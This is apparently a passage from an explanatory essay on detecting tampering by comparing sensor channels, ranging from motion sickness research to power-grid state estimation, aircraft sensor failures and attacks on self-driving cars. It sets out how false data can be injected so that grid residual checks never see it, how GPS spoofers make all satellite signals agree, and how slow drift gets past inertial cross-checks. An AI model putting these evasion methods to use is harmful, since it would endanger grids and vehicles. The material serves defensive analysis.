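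The rubber hand illusion occurs even though people can clearly see that something is odd. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (1998) hid each participant's left arm behind a screen, put a life-sized rubber hand in view, and stroked both hands with paintbrushes at the same time for ten minutes. Participants reported feeling the touch where they saw the brush on the rubber hand, and eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as if it were their own. When participants in a second experiment closed their eyes and pointed to their hidden hand, they pointed too far towards the rubber one, and the error was larger the longer they had felt the illusion.

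In the rubber hand illusion, people see the hand in one place and feel it in another throughout, but they see and feel the strokes at the same time. The match in timing apparently outweighs the conflict in position, and stroking the two hands out of step weakens the illusion. An observer who weighs several kinds of agreement together can therefore accept a false source that matches on one of them.

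None of these experiments shows that the brain loses the information about the conflict. In Rohe and Noppeney's brain scans, the separate estimates were still present alongside the merged one. So when a person doesn't mention a conflict, that is weak evidence that their brain never registered it.

### Conflicts that go away by themselves

If a conflict lasts, the brain can recalibrate by shifting how it interprets one sense until it agrees with another. Gregg Recanzone measured this in *Rapidly Induced Auditory Plasticity* (1998). People heard sounds and saw lights that were always 8 degrees apart. After 20 to 30 minutes, sounds presented alone seemed to have moved by about 8 degrees, towards where the light would have been. (In many other experiments, the shift closes only part of the gap.) A listener who had shifted by the full amount would perceive almost no conflict if the lights came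 back on, so comparing sight with hearing would no longer reveal that the sounds seemed to come from the wrong place.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Prism spectacles displace everything an owl sees to one side. Earlier work had shown that young barn owls adjust their hearing to match the displaced view, but that adults facing one large displacement do not. In *Incremental Training Increases the Plasticity of the Auditory Space Map in Adult Barn Owls* (2002), Brie Linkenhoker and Eric Knudsen introduced the displacement to adults in small steps, and the owls' neural maps of sound did adjust. These owls could later adjust to the full displacement in a single step.

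People adapt to rotation in a similar way. Tilting the head while spinning produces unusual signals from the inner ear, and most people can make only a few such movements before they become severely sick. The review *Motion sickness* (Lackner, 2014) describes experiments in a slowly rotating room in Pensacola, Florida. Participants first made head movements while the room turned at 1 revolution a minute, then moved to faster speeds as they adapted, and could reach 25 revolutions a minute or more. This kind of recalibration is useful to a sailor, but it would also let a patient attacker introduce a false signal gradually.

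An observer that has adapted to unusual conditions can even react to accurate signals as if something were wrong. Sailors who have adapted to a ship, and astronauts back from long missions, often feel disoriented and sick when they return to solid ground (Oman and Cullen, 2014, *Brainstem processing of vestibular sensory exafference*). Their expectations are out of date, though their senses are working normally. The oil-well monitor that labelled ordinary warm weather an attack had a similarly outdated baseline.

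### Neurons that signal a conflict

Sensory conflict can lead to vomiting as well as to merging, separation or adjustment. The vestibular organs of the inner ear sense rotation, linear acceleration and gravity. When a passenger reads below deck on a boat, these organs signal that the body is heaving up and down, while the eyes see a motionless cabin. The most widely cited explanation of motion sickness attributes it to mismatches like this one.

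The mismatch that matters may be between the signals that arrive and those the brain has learned to expect, rather than directly between two senses. James Reason, who helped to develop the theory, first defined it as a mismatch between senses but switched to the newer definition in 1978. Oman and Cullen describe recordings from monkeys that fit the newer version. Nerve fibres from the inner ear respond the same way whether an experimenter turns the monkey or the monkey turns its own head. Certain neurons in the brainstem, often only one connection further on, respond strongly when the experimenter turns the monkey but much less when the monkey turns its own head. If both happen at once, these neurons respond only to the experimenter's part. The brain appears to predict the effects of its own movements and subtract them, leaving only the effects it did not expect.

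This is good evidence that brains calculate a discrepancy. In everyday life they probably use it to correct posture after a push or a stumble, and it causes no nausea then. Sickness typically starts only after several minutes of passive motion, so Oman and Cullen propose that another process adds up the discrepancy over time and produces symptoms once the total passes a threshold.

Thomas Stoffregen, quoted in Scientific American's *Finding Balance*, disputes that sensory conflict is involved in motion sickness. He argues that the brain does not compare the senses directly and that the conflict theory is unfalsifiable, because nobody can determine which sense a person's brain treats as wrong. He and Gary Riccio attribute motion sickness to unstable posture. *Moving in a Moving World* objects that people also get sick sitting or lying down, when they have little posture to control. Lackner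 adds that in controlled experiments the symptoms tended to come before the unsteadiness. The monkey recordings also weaken the claim that the brain makes no such comparison, though they do not show that the comparison causes nausea.

### Treisman's poison hypothesis

Even if conflict does cause motion sickness, it is not obvious why anyone should vomit. Vomiting does nothing to steady a boat. In 1977 the psychologist Michel Treisman proposed that the response evolved to deal with something else. His argument goes roughly as follows:

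1. To control the eyes and head, the brain relates three descriptions of space: one from vision, one from the vestibular system and one from the body's sense of its own position. The relations between them are normally predictable.
2. A poison that reaches the nervous system can disturb these relations, by distorting the senses or the control of movement.
3. In nature, poison was the important cause of repeated and unpredictable disturbances of this kind.
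4. Vomiting removes poison that is still in the stomach, so animals that vomited when such a disturbance occurred were more likely to survive.
5. Ships and cars cause the same disturbance in people who have swallowed nothing harmful. They vomit anyway, as an "accidental byproduct" of the defence.

Alcohol is a familiar example of the second premise. It changes the density of fluid in the inner ear, which keeps the rotation sensors active when the head is still, according to *The gut feeling in motion sickness* (Talsma and de Winkel, 2025). The third premise is a claim about base rates. If poison once caused most of the severe and lasting conflicts, a brain that treated conflict as a sign of poison would usually have been right. Vehicles then made conflict common without poison, so nearly all the alarms became false. The fourth premise also depends on the consequences of each error, since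 a false alarm wastes a meal while a missed poison can kill.

Animals can detect poison more directly through chemical sensors in the gut and brainstem. Golding (2006), in *Motion sickness susceptibility*, therefore describes the supposed conflict detector as a backup that could catch a toxin those sensors had missed, by its effects on the brain. If that is right, the detector is the nearest thing in biology to a tampering alarm. The brain would treat disagreement between its senses as a sign that something had corrupted them, and would respond without identifying which one was wrong.

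### Evidence for the hypothesis

The physiologist K. E. Money defended Treisman in a lecture printed in *Motion Sickness* (1991), a volume from AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group. He argued that Treisman's version of the conflict theory, unlike the plain one, can explain why conflict should produce vomiting "instead of deep breathing, discharge from the nose, or orgasm".

If the vestibular system helps to detect poison, an animal without one should respond less to poison. Money and Bob Cheung tested this prediction by removing the vestibular organs of seven dogs. *Another function of the inner ear* (1983) reports that certain poisons were then less effective at making the dogs vomit. The poisons were injected into muscle, so the result did not depend on irritating the stomach. Lackner notes that people without working vestibular organs are also almost immune to drugs that induce vomiting,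 such as ipecac.

People whose inner ears do not work hardly ever get motion sick. The National Deaf Life Museum's *Motion Sickness* recounts that in the 1960s, US Navy researchers took deaf volunteers with this condition on a rough ferry crossing off Nova Scotia, but had to cancel the experiments because the researchers themselves all fell ill.

The dog experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it shows only that the inner ear contributes to vomiting after some poisons, not that it does so through a conflict between signals. Nerves from the inner ear also reach brainstem areas involved in vomiting, so cutting off their steady input might reduce vomiting simply by making those areas less excitable. Seven dogs is a small sample on which to base an account of how a reflex evolved.

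Golding adds that people who get motion sick easily are also more prone to nausea from toxins, chemotherapy and surgery. A shared detector for motion and poison would explain this, but Golding acknowledges that it could equally be because some people's vomiting reflex is more easily triggered, whatever the cause.

### Evidence against it

Charles Oman, an MIT engineer who built the leading mathematical model of motion sickness, reviewed the poison hypothesis in 2012. He found it plausible but judged the supporting evidence equivocal and some evidence contradictory. He proposed instead that the brainstem has separate systems for maintaining the brain's blood supply, detecting unexpected movement and expelling poison, which share some circuitry but normally work independently. People began taking long passive journeys by boat only some 150 to 200 generations ago. These journeys keep the neurons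 that respond to sensory conflict active for far longer than a stumble does, and their signals spread into the system for vomiting. On this account, the sickness is an accidental effect of the shared circuitry and has no protective function, and no part of the brain has interpreted the conflict as poisoning.

Recent experiments help to show how motion leads to sickness, but they fit both the idea that the sickness is a purpose-built alarm and the idea that it is an accidental side effect, since either could use the same neural pathway. In experiments described in The Scientist's *The Culprits Behind Motion Sickness*, researchers stimulated a particular group of neurons in animals and reproduced many of the symptoms of motion sickness. A drug that blocked a peptide made by those neurons prevented some of the symptoms caused by rotation.

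Another objection is that infants and toddlers rarely get motion sick, even though they put all sorts of things in their mouths and would seem to need protection from poison the most. According to MedLink, a neurology reference work, this is impossible to explain if the response evolved against neurotoxins. Lackner argues that an early human doubled up with nausea would have been easy prey for a sabre-toothed cat, so false alarms may have done much more harm than the loss of a meal. That argument depends on how often the senses conflicted without poison. If they almost never did, as Treisman supposed, false alarms would have done little harm overall.

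Lackner also describes a severe conflict that causes no sickness. A person walks forward on a circular treadmill inside a large striped drum, and the experimenters turn the drum so that the stripes indicate backward movement. Some people feel that they are stepping backwards, and others feel that their forward steps are pushing them back. The brain reinterprets the body's movements to fit what the eyes see. A poison detector that simply measured conflict should have responded here. Lackner considers it unexplained why some conflicts cause sickness and others lead to reinterpretation.

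There are several other explanations for the sickness, but each has problems. It might be a misfiring of reflexes that adjust blood pressure when posture changes, or a punishment that teaches animals to avoid disorienting movements. For example, people without vestibular organs adjust their blood pressure only slightly later than others when tilted, and do not appear to faint often, which suggests the reflexes matter less than the first explanation requires.

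Golding concluded in 2006 that the balance of evidence favoured the poison hypothesis. By 2025 Talsma and de Winkel were calling the evolutionary cause unresolved, and *Motion sickness diagnostic criteria*, written by international specialists, says that no theory is universally accepted. The poison hypothesis has not been refuted, and no rival explains the dog experiment as directly. But its central claim, that natural selection linked sensory conflict to vomiting because such conflict used to be a sign of poisoning, remains largely untested.

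Perception is therefore only a partial model for a tampering alarm. Brains do calculate conflict between the senses, but they mostly use it to combine, separate or correct signals, and the person often can't report it. Motion sickness is the only case in which they might treat conflict as a sign that something has corrupted the senses. Even then, the person may be slow to recognise it. Lackner says trained observers can often see the sickness coming before the sufferer knows that anything is wrong.

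## How strong is the evidence that a disagreement provides?

Treisman's hypothesis works only if poison caused most of the severe sensory conflicts that our ancestors experienced. An operator who treats disagreement between a robot's channels as proof of tampering similarly assumes that tampering causes most such disagreements, which is probably false for most robots. Mud, delay and poor calibration are everyday problems, and few people have a reason to tamper with a particular delivery.

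### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that someone tampers with the robot's channels on 1 trip in 100,000, that the check catches 99% of tampering, and that innocent causes raise the alarm on 1 trip in 1,000. Over 10 million trips, 99 of the 100 tampered trips raise an alarm, but so do about 10,000 of the others. So only about 1% of alarms come from tampering.

Bayes' rule can also be written with odds, which separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate:

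odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm given tampering) / P(alarm given no tampering)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, so the alarm is strong evidence even though tampering remains improbable. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would increase the ratio only from 990 to 1,000, whereas halving the false alarm rate would double it.

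Now suppose that 90% of tamperers coordinate the channels. Their trips show no discrepancy, so the alarm goes off only by accident, 1 time in 1,000. The 100 tampered trips produce 10 × 0.99 + 90 × 0.001, or about 10 alarms, alongside the same 10,000 false ones. Only about 0.1% of alarms now come from tampered trips.

Coordination reduces the value of an absent alarm even more. Without coordination, only 1 of the 9.99 million trips with no alarm involved tampering, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of tampering from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. With coordination, 90 of the trips with no alarm involved tampering, so the probability falls only to 1 in 111,000. A larger share of tamperers will probably coordinate once they learn that the check exists, so a detection rate measured on careless attackers may not last.

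An operator who gets an alarm can run a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its false alarms were independent of the first's, a second alarm would multiply the odds of tampering by 990 again, raising the probability from 1% to about 91%. But if mud on one camera can set off both checks, the second alarm adds very little evidence.

### Where to set the threshold

The share of tampering that a check catches depends on how far the attacker moves the reading, so no check catches 99% of all tampering. When nothing is wrong, the gap between the robot's satellite and camera positions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by a fixed distance moves the centre of the curve without changing its width, so we can calculate how often the gap will exceed any threshold.

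| Alarm threshold | False alarms from noise | 5 m shifts caught | 10 m shifts caught | 28 m shifts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 in 22 | 16% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 16.5 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 20 m | 1 in 16,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

The middle row has the error rates assumed above, but only for shifts of 28 metres. At that threshold, the check misses nine out of ten shifts of 10 metres, enough to take the parcel to the house next door. Lowering the threshold to 10 metres would catch half of them but cause a false alarm every 22 comparisons. Raising the threshold makes each alarm stronger evidence, but genuine alarms become very rare. For a 10-metre shift, the likelihood ratio rises from 11 in the top row to about 360 in the bottom one.

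Disagreement thresholds on real equipment can be wide. An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air, and the wings stall if this angle gets too high. The Boeing 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, the pilots see a disagreement message only when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. The delay filters out brief disturbances, but a steady difference of 9 degrees produces no message.

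Averaging over time is a better way to catch small shifts. If the noise were independent from one second to the next, the average of 100 gaps would have a standard deviation of only half a metre, and a 5-metre shift would be obvious. However, averaging would also expose steady innocent errors, such as those from a camera mounted slightly crooked. With enough data, these errors replace noise as the main source of false alarms. A higher threshold removes only some of them, since a broken sensor can be wrong by any amount.

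### Which channel is false?

Even a genuine alarm doesn't show the operator which sensor is wrong. If the satellite receiver puts the robot at number 12 and the camera puts it at number 20, the two readings would be the same whichever sensor was at fault. The operator can work out which one it is only with outside knowledge, such as how often each sensor fails or who could have had access to it.

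A third channel makes a vote possible. Suppose that p channels measure the same thing, someone has corrupted at most q of them, and noise is small enough to ignore. In the worst case, q corrupted channels all report the same false value. The other p − q report the true value, and they outnumber the corrupted channels only if p is greater than 2q. A vote among three channels can therefore tolerate one corrupted channel, and a vote among five can tolerate two. Four channels are no better than three, because two corrupted channels could produce a tie.

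Detecting that something is wrong takes fewer accurate channels than finding the true value by majority vote. If nine of ten channels report the same falsehood, the one accurate channel still causes a disagreement, but the vote goes nine to one for the falsehood. The vote is safe only if someone has good reason to believe that accurate channels outnumber corrupt ones, and that reason can't come from the readings themselves.

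Most machines don't carry five copies of one sensor. They have sensors that measure different but related things, such as position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out what the more-than-2q rule becomes in that case. They describe the system by a state x, a list of numbers such as the robot's position and speed. A matrix A converts the state at one moment into the state at the next, and a matrix C converts the state into sensor readings. The attacker picks up to q sensors, keeps to those, and can add any numbers to their readings. The other sensors have no noise. It is then possible to recover the true state from T rounds of readings exactly when

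|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z other than zero

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states. Cz lists how much each sensor's first reading would differ between them, CAz does the same for the second reading, and "supp" is the set of sensors for which the difference is not zero. The condition therefore requires that, for every pair of different starting states, more than 2q sensors would at some point give different readings.

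Suppose that only four sensors can distinguish state a from state b, and that the attacker can falsify two. Sensors 1 and 2 read as they would in state a, and sensors 3 and 4 read as they would in state b. The attacker could have falsified sensors 3 and 4 in state a, or sensors 1 and 2 in state b. Both cases produce the same readings, so no method of analysis can distinguish them.

Conversely, if two different states can each explain the readings with at most q falsified sensors, then every sensor that distinguishes those states must be falsified in at least one of the two explanations, so there can be at most 2q such sensors. If each pair of states has more than 2q sensors that distinguish it, only one state can explain the readings this way.

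When all p sensors measure the same number, every sensor distinguishes every pair of values, and the condition reduces to the majority rule. Otherwise, the total number of sensors can be misleading. Suppose the robot has two position sensors and three speed sensors. All five help establish its speed, because two robots that start at the same place with different speeds will soon give different position readings too. But two robots that start 10 metres apart and move at the same speed will always give identical speed readings. Only the two position sensors distinguish those states, so the robot cannot recover its position if an attacker falsifies even one of them.

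Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can survive the falsification of half or more of its sensors, and that "almost all" systems can survive any number below half. "Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen matrices would fail to reach this limit with probability zero. But engineers do not choose matrices at random, and real ones contain many exact zeros, as when a speed sensor does not respond to position. Real systems can therefore fall short of the limit, as the robot with five sensors does.

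It can also be hard to find out how many falsified sensors a particular system can tolerate. The obvious method may have to check every subset of the sensors, about 33,000 subsets for 15 sensors and more than a thousand trillion for 50, and a much faster method is unlikely to exist. Recovering the state is hard for a similar reason, since the ideal method searches for the smallest set of falsified sensors that would explain the readings. The paper's faster alternative chooses the state that minimizes the total size of the falsifications, regardless of how many there are. For several sensors measuring one quantity, this means taking the median. In general, it may tolerate fewer falsified sensors than the ideal method, because it can fail when some group of q sensors responds to a change of state as strongly as all the others combined.

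A similar count applies to a learner that receives several reward signals, some of them corrupt.

### Tampering that no residual can reveal

The more-than-2q rule concerns an attacker who controls up to half of the relevant sensors. An attacker who controls all of them can leave no discrepancy. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved this in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* for a check that power companies use every day.

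A grid's control centre receives m meter readings and uses them to estimate n state variables that it can't measure directly. There are more readings than variables, and the surplus is what makes checking possible. In the linear model that the paper uses, with an attacker included, the readings are

z = Hx + e + a

where x is the true state, H is a matrix that gives the readings each state would produce, e is noise and a is whatever the attacker adds. The control centre's best estimate of the state is

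x̂ = Kz, with K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

W contains 1 divided by each meter's variance, so this is the reliability weighting from cue combination, extended to many readings and many unknowns. The control centre then calculates the readings its estimate implies, Hx̂, and subtracts them from the actual readings to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual is larger than a threshold, the centre concludes that at least one reading is bad. When the noise is normal, the squared residual (scaled by the expected noise) follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which engineers use to set the threshold for the false alarm rate they can accept.

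Suppose the readings would have been z₀ without the attacker, giving the estimate x̂₀. The attacker picks any change c in the state and adds a = Hc. The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiplying out the definition of K gives KH = (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH), which is the identity matrix. So KHc = c.
2. The new estimate is K(z₀ + Hc) = x̂₀ + c. It has moved by exactly the amount that the attacker chose.
3. The new residual is z₀ + Hc − H(x̂₀ + c) = z₀ − Hx̂₀, which is the old residual.

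The false readings leave every component of the residual unchanged, including the noise, so no test of the residual can detect them, whatever its threshold. They are exactly what accurate meters would have reported if the grid had been in the state x + c. Only information from outside the readings could expose them, such as knowledge that x + c is implausible.

Three equally reliable sensors that measure the same quantity are enough to show the possibilities. H is then a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the three readings. Suppose the robot is 10 metres along the street and there is no noise.

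| Attacker adds | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Estimate after removing the worst-fitting sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 | no sensor stands out |
| (5, 0, 0) | 15, 10, 10 | 11.7 | 3.3, −1.7, −1.7 | 10 (correct) |
| (5, 5, 0) | 15, 15, 10 | 13.3 | 1.7, 1.7, −3.3 | 15 (wrong) |

The check cannot detect the attack (5, 5, 5), because it has the form Hc with c = 5. The check does detect (5, 0, 0), and the standard remedy of discarding the reading with the largest residual and recalculating gives the right answer. It also detects (5, 5, 0), but the remedy then discards the only accurate reading. The two remaining readings agree perfectly, so the operator may well believe that the problem is solved.

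We can see why by writing (5, 5, 0) as (5, 5, 5) + (0, 0, −5). The (5, 5, 5) part does not affect the residuals, so they are the same as if the true position were 15 metres and the third sensor were reading 5 metres short. The overall residual is also the same size as in the (5, 0, 0) case, about 4.1, so its size cannot distinguish the two cases.

Power engineers already knew that correlated bad readings can give a good meter the largest residual, and Liu and colleagues describe several methods for handling this. But all of those methods start by testing whether the residual is too large, so an attack of the form Hc never triggers them.

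An attack can be invisible even if the attacker controls only a few of the grid's meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to give one state variable a specific false value usually needed to falsify only 10. Causing any error at all took no more than four, and an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second. So few meters are enough because each variable affects only a few nearby ones. If falsifying four meters can produce an invisible error, then by the more-than-2q rule, applied to a single round of readings, falsifying two well-chosen meters would be enough to make the true state ambiguous.

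The attack has demanding requirements. The attacker has to know H, which depends on how the grid is connected and changes with every repair and outage, and normally only the control centre has that information. An attacker with an out-of-date H would leave some residual, as the attacker in the oil-well simulation probably did. Many of the meters are also behind locked gates. The linear model is an approximation that gets worse for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something odd. But the attack doesn't have to be perfect, because the threshold allows for ordinary noise, and the paper shows how to use that allowance to add further error without raising an alarm.

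### Flight 888T

Two sensors can agree on a false value without an attacker. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for a series of checks before XL Airways Germany was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight. The crew later tested the automatic protections that use those sensors to prevent a stall. They lost control during the test, and all seven people on board died.

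Three days before the crash, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, according to the French report that James Albright reproduces. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at about 32,000 feet, some 40 minutes before the crash. Both vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which was the normal angle for cruising. Two sensors that freeze during the same steady flight will stick at nearly the same value without any coordination.

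The monitoring system did not warn the crew, and the investigators noted that two sensors had become blocked almost simultaneously and at matching angles. The third still worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain let the aircraft slow down and pulled his sidestick all the way back, expecting the protections to take over. They could not, because the two blocked sensors still indicated cruising flight. At 99 knots the third sensor set off the stall warning, and the recording ended 62 seconds later.

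This is the (5, 5, 0) case, with ice instead of an attacker. An Airbus pilot on a forum, vilas (2015), in *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, says that the computers rejected the third sensor's data because it was outnumbered two to one. Another participant objects that the crew received no message about it. A forum post is weak evidence for what the computers did, but a later incident supports the account. In November 2014, two sensors stuck on a Lufthansa A321 near Pamplona, Spain. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that the flight computer rejected the working third sensor because its program treated two similar values as correct.

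The same kind of mistake had the opposite effect that time. The stuck sensors indicated 4.5 degrees, just above the limit of 4.2 for that speed, so the protections lowered the nose of an aircraft that was not about to stall. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that the pilots had to hold the sidestick well back to fly level, and recovered normal control by switching off one of the two air data units that were receiving false angles. The computer had already rejected the third unit, so it no longer had two units that agreed, which it needed to keep the protections active.

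The vote was only one cause of the Perpignan accident. The crew had no training in test flying, and they tried the manoeuvre at 3,000 feet when Airbus's manual called for 14,000. They also continued it below 107 knots, the minimum speed in their own test programme.

One comparison on board did reveal the problem. The A320 estimates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made those estimates differ, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it (*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*). Water in a sensor does not affect fuel consumption, so the fuel-based estimate could reveal the error even when the two frozen sensors agreed with each other.

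Another clue was that the sensors had stopped moving while the aircraft's speed and height changed. A pilot on the forum proposed having the computer check for this. A rule published by the U.S. Department of Transportation later required new flight computer standards on this family of aircraft, with monitoring that can better detect when several sensors are blocked at once.

### Why ten channels are worth fewer than ten

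Engineers add sensors because several independent failures are much less likely than one. Suppose that each of three sensors fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and that failed sensors agree with each other. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about 3 flights in a million, because two or more sensors must fail together. If a common-mode fault, such as a careless rinse, also makes all three fail on 1 flight in 100,000, the majority is wrong on about 13 flights in a million, and 10 of those are due to the common-mode fault.

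Two more sensors would nearly eliminate system failures caused by independent sensor failures, since three of the five sensors would fail independently on only 1 flight in 100 million. The common cause would still affect 10 flights in a million. If all sensor failures were independent, the extra sensors would make the system 300 times safer, but with the common cause they prevent less than a quarter of system failures.

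Smaller shared errors have a similar effect on measurements. Suppose N channels each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

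variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With independent errors it would be σ²/N. So the N channels are worth only N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ however many channels there are. The gap between any two channels, meanwhile, has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which gets smaller as the errors become more alike. For ten position sensors that each have a standard deviation of 4 metres:

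| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent sensors | Standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation of the gap between two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.3 m | 5.7 m |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.7 m | 5.4 m |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 m | 1.8 m |

As the errors become more correlated, the sensors agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. An operator who judged the sensors by their agreement would trust the bottom row most, although the average of its ten sensors is barely more accurate than a single sensor.

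Channels that fail from a common cause don't always agree. When ice crystals obstructed the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the flight control system rejected the airspeed data and disconnected the autopilot, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. The system had detected the problem but lacked the information it needed to continue as before. The pilots then lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

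An intruder can also be a common cause, which affects what to count when applying the more-than-2q rule. The oil wells had 15 instruments but only three gateways. Counting instruments suggests that the operator could tolerate up to seven false ones, provided that enough instruments respond to each quantity. But if each gateway carried five instruments, an intruder who took over two gateways would control ten instruments.

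## Can cross-checks catch spoofed sensors?

An attacker can make several channels agree on a falsehood without breaking into a network. Sensors respond to light, sound and radio waves no matter who sends them, and one transmitter can imitate many sources. Satellite positioning is a good first example because receivers already compare the satellites' signals with each other.

### Satellites that agree on the wrong place

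A positioning receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance. It has to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, which takes four satellites. Any others provide a check. If the delivery robot's receiver picks up nine, it has five surplus measurements and can calculate a residual, as a power grid's control centre does. One counterfeit signal among eight genuine ones usually leaves a large residual, and the receiver can drop the signal that fits worst.

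A spoofer who counterfeits all nine signals avoids this. The transmitter gives each signal the timing it would have at some false position, so the nine distances fit together as well as genuine ones. In the notation of the power-grid attack, the spoofer has added Hc, where c is the change in position, and the residual stays the same. The trip from the transmitter to the robot delays all nine signals equally, so the receiver treats that delay as clock error. The nine satellites therefore count as only one channel against this attacker, as do the oil-well instruments behind a single gateway.

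The comparison therefore needs a channel that the transmitter does not affect. Inertial sensors provide one, because they measure a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, which a false radio signal does not change. Software can add up these measurements to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes the usual combination, in which satellites give absolute positions and inertial sensors are used to update the estimate when satellites are unavailable.

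Position estimates calculated from measured acceleration drift, because a constant error b in the acceleration grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is 2 centimetres after two seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A spoofer who shifts the reported position by 20 metres in two seconds is therefore easy to catch, but one who shifts it by 10 centimetres a second has moved it only 6 metres after a minute, when drift alone could explain 18.

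Many systems also use the satellite position to correct inertial drift. The software may then mistake the slow false movement for inertial error and remove the discrepancy, much as adult owls adapted to prisms when the displacement came in small steps. The delivery robot has some protection because it can match its camera's view to a map, which does not drift. An aircraft over the ocean has fewer landmarks to use for this check.

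### Where the disagreement gets lost

In late fusion, the vehicle's software keeps a separate result for each sensor, as the brain seems to do for each sense. One program lists the objects in the camera image, another lists the objects in the lidar data, and a third matches the lists. If the lidar list contains a pedestrian and the camera list does not, the mismatch is easy to find.

In early fusion, software combines the raw data, or simple features of them, before it recognises anything. It might attach to each lidar point the colour and texture of the pixel in the same direction, then pass everything to one neural network that produces a single list of objects. This can work better for faint objects. A distant cyclist who is a smudge in the picture and four points in the lidar data might be missing from separate camera and lidar lists but recognisable from the combined data. However, early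 fusion produces no separate camera list, so a later program can't detect that the camera alone would have missed the pedestrian.

An early-fusion network may still reject a crude forgery, since the real pedestrians in its training data had matching camera pixels. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that forgeries that ignored the camera succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. But rejecting a false object does not alert anyone to the attack.

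Late fusion can lose the disagreement too, as Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, explain. Many vehicles follow each object from frame to frame and keep a running score L, the logarithm of the odds that the object is real:

probability that the object is real = e^L / (1 + e^L)

A detection close to the expected position raises L. If a sensor fails to detect the object, L changes by log(1 − P_D), where P_D is the probability that the sensor would detect a real one. Suppose a fake object exists only in the lidar data, each lidar detection adds 3 to L, and the camera normally detects 90% of real objects. Each missed camera detection subtracts only 2.3, so L rises by 0.7 per frame. After ten frames L reaches 7, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the object is real, even though the camera never detected it.

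If the scores were kept separate, the disagreement would be obvious, with +30 for the lidar and −23 for the camera. The researchers built a monitor that keeps both scores and rejects an object when they differ too much. They also built a stricter late-fusion design, in which each sensor's software independently tracks objects in three dimensions and the system keeps only the objects that both have tracked.

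They tested these designs on recorded driving scenes, 36 from the KITTI dataset and 135 from nuScenes. Their attacker could alter the lidar's data from inside the sensor, for example through malicious firmware, but had no access to the camera. The table gives the share of scenes in which the attack made the vehicle register a danger that did not exist, with KITTI first.

| Design | Fake object added | Lidar recording played backwards |
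|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 97% / 100% | 36% / 32% |
| Camera and lidar fused | 56% / 36% | 44% / 23% |
| Fused, with disagreement monitor | 25% / 22% | 17% / 14% |
| Separate tracks compared | 3% / 2% | 14% / 2% |

Adding a camera helped against the fake object, but explicitly comparing the two sensors helped much more. On KITTI, ordinary fusion did worse than lidar alone against the reversed recording. One reason is that a system with two sensors can rely almost entirely on one. In a tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues examined, 100-pixel errors in the camera detections barely affected tracking, while half-metre errors in the lidar detections made it much worse. Baidu's Apollo driving software also fuses both sensors, but in a simulator, a fake lidar object made the car brake hard, and a reversed recording made it crash into a stopped car.

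The stricter checks lose more real objects when an attacker deletes a vehicle from the lidar data. The table doesn't show this because it counts only false dangers. Under this attack on KITTI, ordinary fusion lost an extra 0.06 objects per frame, since the camera usually made up for the loss. The monitor lost an extra 0.42 and the comparison of separate tracks lost 0.43, nearly as many as a vehicle with no camera (0.49). Both designs treat an object that only one sensor reports as fake, so they discard the camera's correct report, and an attacker can exploit this weakness.

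### Comparing a sensor with its own past

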